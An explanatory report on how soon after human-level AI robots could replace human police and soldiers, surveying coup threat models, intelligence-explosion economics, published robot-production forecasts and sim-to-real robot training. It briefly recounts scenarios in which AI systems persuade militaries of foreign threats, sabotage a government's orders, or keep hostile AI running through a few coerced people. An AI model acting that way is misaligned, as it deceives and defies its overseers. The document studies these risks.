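# How Soon After Human-Level AI Could Robots Replace Human Enforcers?

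## What is being timed, and why the delay matters

Governments rely on people to use force at home. Police officers make arrests, soldiers clear squares, guards run prisons and agents watch suspects, and any of these human enforcers can refuse an order. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led researchers to ask whether machines could do this work instead, and how soon. AI that plans, writes and does science as well as people may arrive well before machines that can hold a riot line or search a house. During that delay, a ruler could draw on enormous machine intelligence but would still need human enforcers. Some forecasters expect the delay to last a few years, others several decades.

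Tsar Nicholas II of Russia fell when his enforcers stopped obeying. On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the capital. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out against the crowds and killed their commanding officer. Other regiments joined them within hours, the government lost the city, and on 15 March the Tsar abdicated on the advice of his own generals. In many other uprisings, the troops fired and the ruler stayed in power. But a ruler's dependence on human enforcers gives the population a chance that they will refuse, and the ruler has to weigh that chance before giving the order.

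*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) extends the point from soldiers to officials and workers. Even dictators need these people to run the state and the economy, so power is spread over many people. AI systems and robots loyal to one person would remove that constraint. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) similarly argues that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do.

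The argument assumes that the machines would obey. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. In one of its scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. If developers did build in a firm refusal of unlawful orders, that refusal would depend on a handful of design decisions rather than the consciences of thousands of soldiers. A ruler's dependence on human enforcers could also weaken long before it ends. Loyal AI in government offices could help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents, and a ruler could presumably use the same tools against wavering officers.

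### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, offers a practical test of whether you could give the system a task, as you would a skilled employee, and expect competent work. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best human experts in almost every field.

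In automated AI research, AI systems design and improve AI with little or no human labour. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that the complete version, which needs no human intervention, is often called recursive self-improvement. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, much depends on whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who can produce the next doubling, and so on until something else limits progress.

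Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn that question into a condition that one can, at least roughly, check against data. They use elasticities: an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability), $C$ for AI capability and $R$ for research effort. Progress then speeds up by itself, with no extra staff or chips, if

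$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The second is how much more research effort a more capable AI supplies, and the third is how much capability rises when efficiency does. If the product of the three is above 1, each gain produces a larger proportional gain in the next round, while below 1 the gains fade unless people keep adding resources. The paper calls the first case self-sustaining acceleration and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. "Intelligence explosion" more often just means self-sustaining acceleration, and that sense is enough for questions about robots.

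An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour. Today a country that doubles its factories doesn't double its output, because it has no extra workers to staff them. If the factories could also build the workers, that limit would disappear and output could compound. This need not happen at the same time as an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects an intelligence explosion lasting months, with factories and robots following, and another that expects chips and robots to drive a more gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. Which camp is right matters a great deal for the timing of robot forces, because it determines whether the engineers working on motors and batteries would be roughly as good as today's or vastly better.

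Robotic coercion is the use of machines in place of human enforcers to watch, deter, disperse, detain or kill people. These tasks make very different physical demands. Watching needs cameras, software and hardly any moving parts, while pulling a struggling person out of a car without killing them needs strength, balance and a sense of touch.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The delay runs from AGI to the day when machines can replace most human enforcers in at least one large state. That requires more than a successful prototype, because the state needs enough working machines to do the job across its territory, the means to keep them running, and some reason to trust them.

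The length of the delay depends on what counts as human-level AI, so two forecasters could agree on the date of every invention and still report different delays. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. By that definition, robot control is mostly solved when the delay begins. If AGI instead means a system that excels at desk work but is still clumsy with physical objects, the delay includes the time needed to finish developing robot control.

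The delay also depends on when AGI arrives. Companies are already designing and selling robots, and any work they finish before AGI shortens the delay after it. If AGI comes soon, more of that work will remain, so an early AGI could mean a longer delay even though robot forces arrive at an earlier date. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for long-run economic growth, but those few years are what matter to people living under a ruler who has AGI and no robot police.

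There are also several places where one could stop the clock, and arguments about the delay often slide between them.

A small loyal unit commanding many machines would come earliest. The ruler would still need people, but perhaps hundreds instead of hundreds of thousands, and could choose them for loyalty. Whether such a unit could take power is a separate question from whether it could police a country afterwards.

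At the end point defined above, machines have replaced most enforcers, and a refusal by the remaining officers would no longer cripple the state's ability to use force. But people would still have to repair the machines, make spare parts and run the power stations, and those workers could strike.

An economy that needs no human labour would close off that route as well. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, because AI workers could replace the people who stopped work. This is by far the most demanding of the end points, since it requires automating mines, chip plants and construction sites as well as barracks, and a state could have robot police for years without reaching it.

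### Five stages that overlap

Between AGI and a robot force that could do without most human enforcers lie five kinds of work:

1. Control software, which turns an instruction such as "clear this stairwell" into movement in a building the machine has never seen.
2. Hardware design: motors, gearboxes, hands, batteries and sensors that are good enough, cheap enough and tough enough.
3. Factory build-up, which means converting or constructing plants and also raising the output of every supplier.
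4. Robots building robots, when machine labour starts to take over the expansion of production from hired workers.
5. Testing and fielding: trials, maintenance, spare parts, and commanders who are willing to send the machines out.

Binder thinks the first two would cause very little delay. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. In his view, these machines lacked only a cheap and competent mind to control them. The examples do show that a well-controlled machine can do skilled physical work, but they are much weaker evidence that one could carry its own battery up six flights of stairs while someone attacks it.

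The end point doesn't strictly require the fourth stage either. A large state's police and armed forces number in the low millions, and the car industry makes far more vehicles than that every year. Ordinary factories with human staff might therefore be able to build a robot force, though more slowly. An economy without human labour, however, would need robots to build robots.

Adding up the time each stage takes overstates the delay, because stages can overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software takes two years, hardware design two, factory build-up three and testing two. Done one after another, they take nine years. But suppose software and design start together, factory build-up starts one year into the design work, and testing starts on early machines a year before the factories reach full output. Factory build-up then runs from year one to year four and testing from year three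 to year five, so the whole process takes five years.

The same example shows why a breakthrough may not shorten the delay. If software took half as long, the force would still be ready in year five, because the software was already finished a year before testing needed it, but if the factories took a year less, the force would be ready a year sooner. The delay depends on the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, so using AI to make a stage ten times faster shortens the total only if that stage is on the chain. Overlapping stages also risks wasted work, since a company that tools up for a design that then fails its trials has to do some of the work twice.

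AI laboratories have already run into this in their own work. Anthropic found that once its Claude models were producing more code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and the last tenth still goes at human speed, the job gets at most ten times faster.

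### Automated AI research in late 2026

By the laboratories' own figures, AI now does a large part of AI research under supervision. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a November update in which the estimated success rate on such tasks had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October, though OpenAI cautioned that the rise may only reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Anthropic reports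 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises; Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The index is based on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records, and according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude models both studied the tasks and graded the degree of automation, which is a reason to trust the upward trend more than the exact figure.

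Outside tests give a more mixed picture. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and reached 15% of the paper's improvement. Using rough values for their condition, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase since early 2025 has been about 9%, which puts the product in the formula near 0.6. That estimate relies on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's own staff, which the paper considers very likely too high, but it is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the current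 value could be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since measured the pace at Anthropic directly. In an 11-week assessment covered in Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, a figure it calls uncertain. Both results can be right, because AI can speed up progress while a company keeps adding chips and staff, even if its effect is too weak to sustain the acceleration alone. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model.

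## Published forecasts of the delay between human-level AI and robot forces

Few published forecasts directly estimate when robot police or armies could arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a scenario in which superintelligence leads to a small robot army within months. Others estimate the timing of something a robot force would need, such as mass production, or something far beyond it, such as an economy that runs without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could keep itself going if every human died. *Android Dreams* (2025), an essay by a former employee of Tesla's Optimus robot project, describes the spread of robots through the economy up to 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo has also guessed at robot output in an online exchange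 with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours.

| Author and date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | A million new robots a month, end of 2028 | About 1 year | AI runs the build-up; US–China arms race; governments waive red tape |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | New autonomous weapons in quantity, 2029 | 1 to 2 years | As above |
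| Kokotajlo, reply to Todd | Superintelligence | A billion humanoids a year | About 1 year | AI oversees every step; governments waive red tape |
| Kokotajlo, reply to Todd | Wartime-style mobilisation | A billion humanoids a year | About 5 years | People run everything |
| Cotra, *Asterisk* issue 14 | The debate | AI that needs no human labour | More likely than not within 10 years | Large gains in AI; companies automate physical work and software in parallel |
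| Lee, *Asterisk* issue 14 | The debate | AI that needs no human labour | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 | 10–20% chance that it never happens |
| Lee, *Asterisk* issue 14 | A prototype with human physical abilities | 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots | 10 to 20 years | Ordinary industrial roll-out |
| *Android Dreams*, November 2025 | Human-level virtual AI, 2029 | Robots that can do most tasks in unfamiliar places, 2031 | About 2 years | Laboratories learn to train robots from ordinary video |
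| *Android Dreams*, November 2025 | Human-level virtual AI, 2029 | Robots account for half of world GDP, 2045 | About 16 years | No superintelligence until after 2045 |

Only the row on autonomous weapons covers anything like an armed force. The two rows on AI that needs no human labour cover the timing of a self-sufficient economy, and the rest cover the timing of robots in general.

### *AI 2027* and its robot army

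AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AI go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task in the course of 2027. They call that pace roughly their median guess, and think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In the branch where the race continues, the leading American system persuades the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules and let AI act as the central planner. Factory workers take its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month, and in 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry.

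This speed depends on converting existing factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car plants might make 100,000 robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues picture the conversion going about five times faster than in the Second World War, because superintelligent systems would guide each worker and follow up with each supplier. They call this a reasonable guess but are very uncertain. Their example is a data centre that Elon Musk built in about a tenth of the normal time, according to Nvidia's chief executive, though they treat that claim with caution. Data centres are also easier to build quickly because they use equipment that suppliers already sell. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years after a demand shock, with people running the factories.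 The scenario has 12 million robots of all kinds after one year.

In the scenario's other ending, the company stops to replace an AI it can't trust, and the robots arrive slightly sooner. In February 2028, the company expects to be making a million robots a month by the middle of the year. By May, the new robots match human dexterity in most kinds of movement, and the Pentagon gets them first, but the robot army is still "much smaller than human armies".

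Only some of the million robots a month could work as enforcers. Kokotajlo and colleagues include autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment in the count, and many of the machines are fixed in place. If, purely for illustration, one in ten could do an enforcer's job, that would be 1.2 million a year. At a constant rate, a large state would need two or three years of output to replace a force in the low millions.

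They give no date for that replacement. Their discussion of coups relies on a lower threshold. Once an AI-controlled army is stronger than the human one, it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. A loyal AI security service comes after the new dictator has taken over. But the machines may not be loyal to the ruler who fields them. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests around 2030, and its own AI systems sabotage the attempt.

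The group's dates for AI have since moved back. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments take decisive action. If the one-year interval still held, production would reach a million robots a month around 2031. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a deal between the two governments that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the project's announcement, governments also negotiate severe limits on robot production. World output in the scenario still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans do paid work. Such an economy presumably has many robots well before superintelligence. The size of a robot force would then depend at least as much on what governments allow as on what factories can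 make.

### Kokotajlo's reply to Todd

Kokotajlo's exchange with Todd helps distinguish what superintelligence would add from what people could manage alone. Todd had estimated that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years. Kokotajlo first considered a world without superintelligence in which everyone believes humanoids are the key to winning a war. From a quick look at the data, he thought output of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in a year or two early in the Second World War, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. He imagined robot output growing tenfold every year from a base of 10,000, which gives a billion after five years.

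As Todd pointed out, the wartime factories didn't sustain that pace for five years, and the difference becomes large as it compounds. Denain and Rivière estimate that American fighter production multiplied by 2.8 each year during the war. Five years of growth at that rate would raise output from 10,000 robots a year to about 1.7 million.

Kokotajlo guessed that, with superintelligence in charge at every level, output would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year, most of them much more sophisticated than today's. He found a faster pace easier to imagine than a slower one, but acknowledged that he might be biased. *AI 2027*, which he led, puts output at about 12 million robots a year at roughly the same distance from superintelligence, some 80 times fewer. Part of the gap may come from the date from which the delay is measured, because the AI in the scenario doesn't become "wildly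 superintelligent" until the middle of 2028. Still, such different guesses from the same forecaster are a good reason not to rely too heavily on either.

Kokotajlo also had in mind a robot that could replace factory and construction workers, but might need to stay plugged in, wear out after a year and do some tasks at half speed. That could be good enough for a production line, but a police robot that has to stay near a socket couldn't patrol a city, though it might guard a prison corridor. So even if he is right about a billion robots, most of them might be no use as enforcers.

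### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems so fully integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that they need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep growing their population. If a plague killed everyone, they would still run the power stations, make repairs, mine quartz and turn it into chips. She thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

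A state could have robot police long before self-sufficiency, so Lee's median of 50 years does not estimate the delay. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. Lee and Cotra also count from the time of the debate rather than from AGI. Cotra recalled Lee writing that the necessary cognitive ability might well exist within 10 years. If it did, most of his 50 years would fall after AGI.

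Lee's pessimism comes largely from how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, which makes sidewalk delivery robots. The robots worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, probably because they need repairs and human help and earn thin margins. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Based on cases like these, Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with human physical abilities and 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. The roboticist Brooks similarly thinks getting things to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

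#### Brains or bodies

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the problem is mostly their AI, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, many usable robots would already exist when good enough AI arrived, and the question would be how many more were needed.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also a long way behind. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is "just physics", but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and no current robot has touch sensors close to those in a human hand. A prototype might also cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

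Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, goes further. He wrote that today's humanoids "will not learn how to be dexterous" however much investors spend on training them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, understood his argument to be that robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so there are no data to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could use different sensors, just as driverless cars add lidar and radar to their cameras. Brooks's objection is strongest against companies that hope to make current hands dexterous through training. It is weaker if AI can design better hands, as the faster forecasts assume.

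Cotra then asked whether one should simply extend the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output doubled every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing, where costs fall fairly predictably as output grows, but not for repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out isn't worth buying. Reliability is also hard to forecast. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

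A government that didn't trust its officers might accept a less reliable robot than a warehouse owner would, even one whose elbow failed every week. But a warehouse owner can station a person beside the robot for the few jobs it can't do, and that is much less attractive to a ruler who wants to do without people.

#### Tacit knowledge and the last 1%

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that aren't in any textbook, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from failing.

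Cotra answered that companies would profit from automating those workers' jobs, so they would train AI on what the workers know. She added that AI might also become good enough at learning to pick up an unfamiliar task by reading about it, trying it badly and improving through trial and error. Lee doubted that automating the jobs would be profitable, because he assumed that most routine work in chip plants is already automated and that people are there mainly to handle breakdowns. Collier and Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and that a shortage of trained people holds back new plants elsewhere. Lee agreed that people would push for this kind of automation but still doubted that it would bring big gains.

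This argument matters less for a robot police force than for self-sufficiency, because the Taiwanese technicians would still be working. But police officers also have tacit knowledge. Some of what they know about a neighbourhood is not recorded in any database, and a ruler who dismissed them would lose it.

The two differ less on a weaker milestone, AI running a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. This arrangement resembles the factories in *AI 2027* and the first stage of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, where AI directs human labour before robots replace it. Cotra asked whether only thousands of people could be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee didn't think so, because even if robots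 did 99% of many jobs, someone would have to be there for the other 1%. For a resource mined in Chile, that person would have to be in Chile.

Cotra would like researchers to track how many people AI systems still depend on. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. If that number fell to thousands, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep hostile AI running. A similar count for a robot police force would show roughly how many people could still stop it by striking.

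Cotra's probability depends partly on a route without humanoids, in which superintelligence invents tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee grants that a clever enough AI would probably figure something out, but suspects it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. It may be similarly hard to build a steel and plastic hand that matches a human one, which can heal itself.

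Cotra and Lee agree more about what to watch over the next few years. Cotra wants to see graphs of robot hands' improvement and humanoid output, and to know how much of the work of producing chips and electricity still needs people. Lee will look at how many humanoids there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, he would take that as a sign he was wrong, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If only specialised robots improve, he will expect people to remain essential. The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

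### *Android Dreams*: robots before superintelligence

In *Android Dreams*, human-level virtual AI arrives in 2029, when a fictional American laboratory gives its models long-term memory that lets them keep learning. General-purpose robots follow in 2031, according to the author's announcement, reposted in *Research Notes*. They do most tasks as well as the average human in places they have never seen.

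A lack of data is the main obstacle until then. Language models had a whole internet of text to learn from, while the largest set of recorded robot actions is less than 0.01% of that size. Robots also can't practise billions of times in the real world, as language models can with maths problems. So companies teach robots one job at a time, which takes months of data collection each time, and the leading American firm has little more than 100,000 robots in use by 2030. Robots that build robots don't set off rapid growth until 10 to 15 years after the essay's publication, or between 2035 and 2040. The author expects raw materials, factory design and organisation to slow this growth.

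In this forecast, superintelligence arrives only after 2045, following the growth of the robot industry, whereas in *AI 2027* it arrives first. If this forecast is right, no superintelligent AI will be available to help with engineering while the industry grows.

*Android Dreams* briefly discusses armed forces. In its scenario, the leading American laboratory won't sell to the military because its employees refuse, so other firms supply Washington. US rules require a person to watch and approve every violent act. The laboratory's Chinese rival is willing to sell to the military. The essay gives no year for these developments, but at some point after 2031 Chinese companies are making millions of humanoids a week. At that rate, one or two weeks of production would match the number of police in a large state, and this may happen long before robots account for half of world GDP.

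### How much of the spread is real disagreement

These intervals range from about one year to 50, but much of that range comes from different end points. If *AI 2027* and Lee are given the same target of 100 million robots, the ratio between their intervals falls from 50 to somewhere between three and five. In *AI 2027*, robot output is a million a month at the end of 2028, in an economy that would double in about a year if it stood alone. If robot output also doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in late 2031, almost four years after superintelligence. Lee allows 10 to 20 years from a working prototype.

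A police force would need even fewer robots. Three million is about five doublings short of 100 million, so if the number doubled every year, Lee's timetable would give a state three million robots 5 to 15 years after the prototype. He doesn't think the prototype exists yet, so the time needed to develop one would have to be added.

Some of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about who does the engineering. Lee assumes ordinary companies, while *AI 2027* assumes around a million superintelligences. In his reply to Todd, Kokotajlo allows people five years for a task that he thinks would take superintelligence one. Someone who accepts both figures but doubts that superintelligence will soon follow AGI could therefore expect a delay several times longer than the one in *AI 2027*.

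The disagreement between Cotra and Lee can't be explained this way, because they are forecasting the same thing from the same starting date. Her median is at most 10 years, while his is 50. They disagree about how close today's robot bodies are to good enough, and about how fast AI far above human level could invent something better. Real cases support Lee's forecast, but human engineers did the work in all of them, so the same roll-out would probably take less time with AGI. The faster forecasts have no comparable cases to support them, because nobody has yet seen how superintelligence would affect the speed of a factory conversion. Kokotajlo's shortest intervals depend on his fivefold speed-up, which could be far too high or far too low.

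## How simulation could speed up robot learning

Developing control software is probably the stage that AI could speed up first, because much of the work happens inside computers. A robot that learns by trial and error on a real floor breaks its parts, needs someone to pick it up, and can practice only in real time. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damaging anything. Engineers train the control software in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. The software, called a policy, is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings many times a second and returns commands to the motors.

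Skills practiced in simulation have transferred well to real robots for flying and walking, but much less well for work with the hands. Enforcers need to do both kinds of work, so how soon robots could replace them depends heavily on whether AI could close that gap, and on whether an AGI would need the practice at all.

### How a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross rough ground and climb stairs. They started with a physics model that calculates, every five thousandths of a second, how motors, gravity and contact with the ground move the robot's parts. ANYmal's motors act through springs, which are hard to describe with equations, so a separate neural network estimates the force the motors deliver.

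Fifty times a second, the policy receives the robot's speed, tilt and joint positions, along with 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It returns a target position for each joint. At first the commands are more or less random and the robot falls over. To improve them, the team wrote a reward, a running score of how well the robot is doing. Up to a common factor, it looks like this:

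$$r = e^{-\lVert v^*-v\rVert^2/0.25}\;-\;4v_z^2\;-\;0.00002\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2\;+\;\dots$$

Here $v^*$ is the horizontal velocity the operator requested, $v$ is the actual one, $v_z$ is the body's vertical velocity, and $\tau$ stands for the turning forces in the joints. The first term is 1 when the robot matches the requested velocity exactly, 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second, and about 0.02 when it is off by a full metre per second. The other two terms shown penalise bouncing and effort, and six more discourage things like jerky movements and collisions or encourage longer steps. After each short burst of practice, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to a better score than expected become more likely.

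Thousands of copies of the robot practise at once. Each starts on easy ground and moves to a harder patch when it walks off the edge of its current one. Stair steps are 5 cm high at the easiest level and 20 cm at the hardest. If a robot covers less than half the distance it should, it goes back a level.

A policy trained on a single simulated floor could come to depend on that floor's grip. So the team gave each robot a different friction coefficient, between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and shoved the robots every ten seconds. Other teams also vary the masses of objects and the delay between a command and the motor's response.

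Finally, the team copied the policy to the physical robot with no further training, and the robot walked up and down real stairs. It was less robust than in simulation because its own map of the ground was "far from perfect". The problems mostly appeared at high speed, so the team limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second, a slow walking pace.

The same method worked in simulation for other robot designs. Adding an arm to ANYmal required retraining but no changes to the set-up, and a two-legged robot needed only one extra reward term. If that holds for more complicated machines, engineers could have a new walking policy within hours of changing a robot's legs, which would make it much easier to develop software and hardware at the same time.

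### Years of practice in a day

The final training run used 4,096 simulated robots. Each took 24 steps between updates of the policy, and there were 1,500 updates. At 50 steps per second, that comes to

$$\frac{4096 \times 24 \times 1500}{50} \approx 2.95 \text{ million seconds} \approx 34 \text{ days}$$

of practice in under 20 minutes, on one graphics processor (GPU). A day contains 72 periods of 20 minutes, so a GPU working at that rate would get through about 2,460 days of practice, or 6.7 years, every day.

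More generally, $N$ copies that each run at $s$ times real speed produce $Ns/365$ years of practice per day. In this case $s$ was only about 0.6, including the time spent updating the policy, so each simulated robot accumulated practice more slowly than a real one would have, and the entire speedup came from the number of copies.

A thousand such GPUs would produce 6,700 years of practice a day, but they wouldn't train one policy a thousand times faster. Rudin and colleagues found that, with the amount of data per update held fixed, performance fell sharply when they used too many simulated robots, because each one contributed too short a stretch of movement to learn from. Between 2,048 and 4,096 robots worked best.

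It would make more sense to use the extra GPUs to run many different experiments at once, and automated AI research could help a great deal with this. The walking reward took some tuning, since early versions produced robots that dragged a leg or held their bodies oddly high or low. A language model that can write code could presumably write a reward, look at the resulting gait and try again. At 20 minutes per attempt, a thousand GPUs would complete 72,000 attempts a day, far more than a team of people could review.

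### Randomising the simulator

No simulator matches the world exactly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tried making the simulator varied instead of accurate. To help a robot locate an object on a table from a single camera image, they trained a network on crude computer-generated images with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. They reasoned that if the images varied enough, the real world might look like another variation.

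On 480 real photographs, the network located objects to within 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. When a robot used two of the best detectors to pick objects out of clutter, it succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. The variety of random textures mattered, because accuracy fell significantly when the team used fewer than 1,000. But the network only located the objects, and ordinary planning software moved the arm, so the experiment didn't test whether the simulated physics of touching things would transfer to the real world.

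OpenAI tested that two years later with a human-like hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a program that widens the randomisation automatically. For each property, such as the cube's size, the program keeps a lower and an upper limit and regularly tests the policy at one of them. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed over four times as much as the lightest.

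The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. The team then gave the real hand ten attempts at a fixed sequence of moves, as difficult as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. It got at least halfway in six attempts and finished in two. In all ten attempts, sensors inside the cube measured the position of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

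Randomisation clearly helped the vision system work on real images. Without it, the system's error in judging the cube's orientation was about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images, which is too large to be useful. With it, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The policy also had a memory, which it seemed to use to adapt to the particular cube and hand. In simulation, its cube flips became about 1.6 seconds faster during an attempt, and its performance partly recovered after the team disabled one of the hand's joints. Robots in a large force would each wear slightly differently, so such adaptation would be very useful.

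Still, a simulator can be a poor guide to which policy will work on a real robot. On the easier task of turning a block, OpenAI trained two policies for the same length of time, one with simulator settings that varied within ranges engineers had set and one with ranges that widened automatically. The first averaged 42.5 successes in a row in simulation, out of a possible 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. The second averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. An older policy that had averaged 18.8 on the real hand averaged only 4 when the team ran it again, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed.

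An AI system that generated thousands of promising policies a day would therefore still have to find out which ones worked on real robots. Physical trials were so slow that OpenAI tested only seven policies on the block, ten times each. A company with thousands of robots could run many more trials at once, but each would take as long as it does now. Physical trials would then become the constraint, as code review did at Anthropic.

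### Why hands are harder than legs and wings

The most impressive case of transfer so far is in flight. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that races small drones at their physical limits. Swift learned mainly in simulation, with some data from real flights, and estimated its speed and position using only onboard sensors. It raced three human champions, two of whom had won world titles in international leagues, and won several races against each.

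Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks there is a physical reason why flying and walking transfer from simulation to real robots so much better than handling objects. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) explains that gripping something depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness, all of which are very hard to measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, so a simulation can look entirely realistic and still teach the wrong thing.

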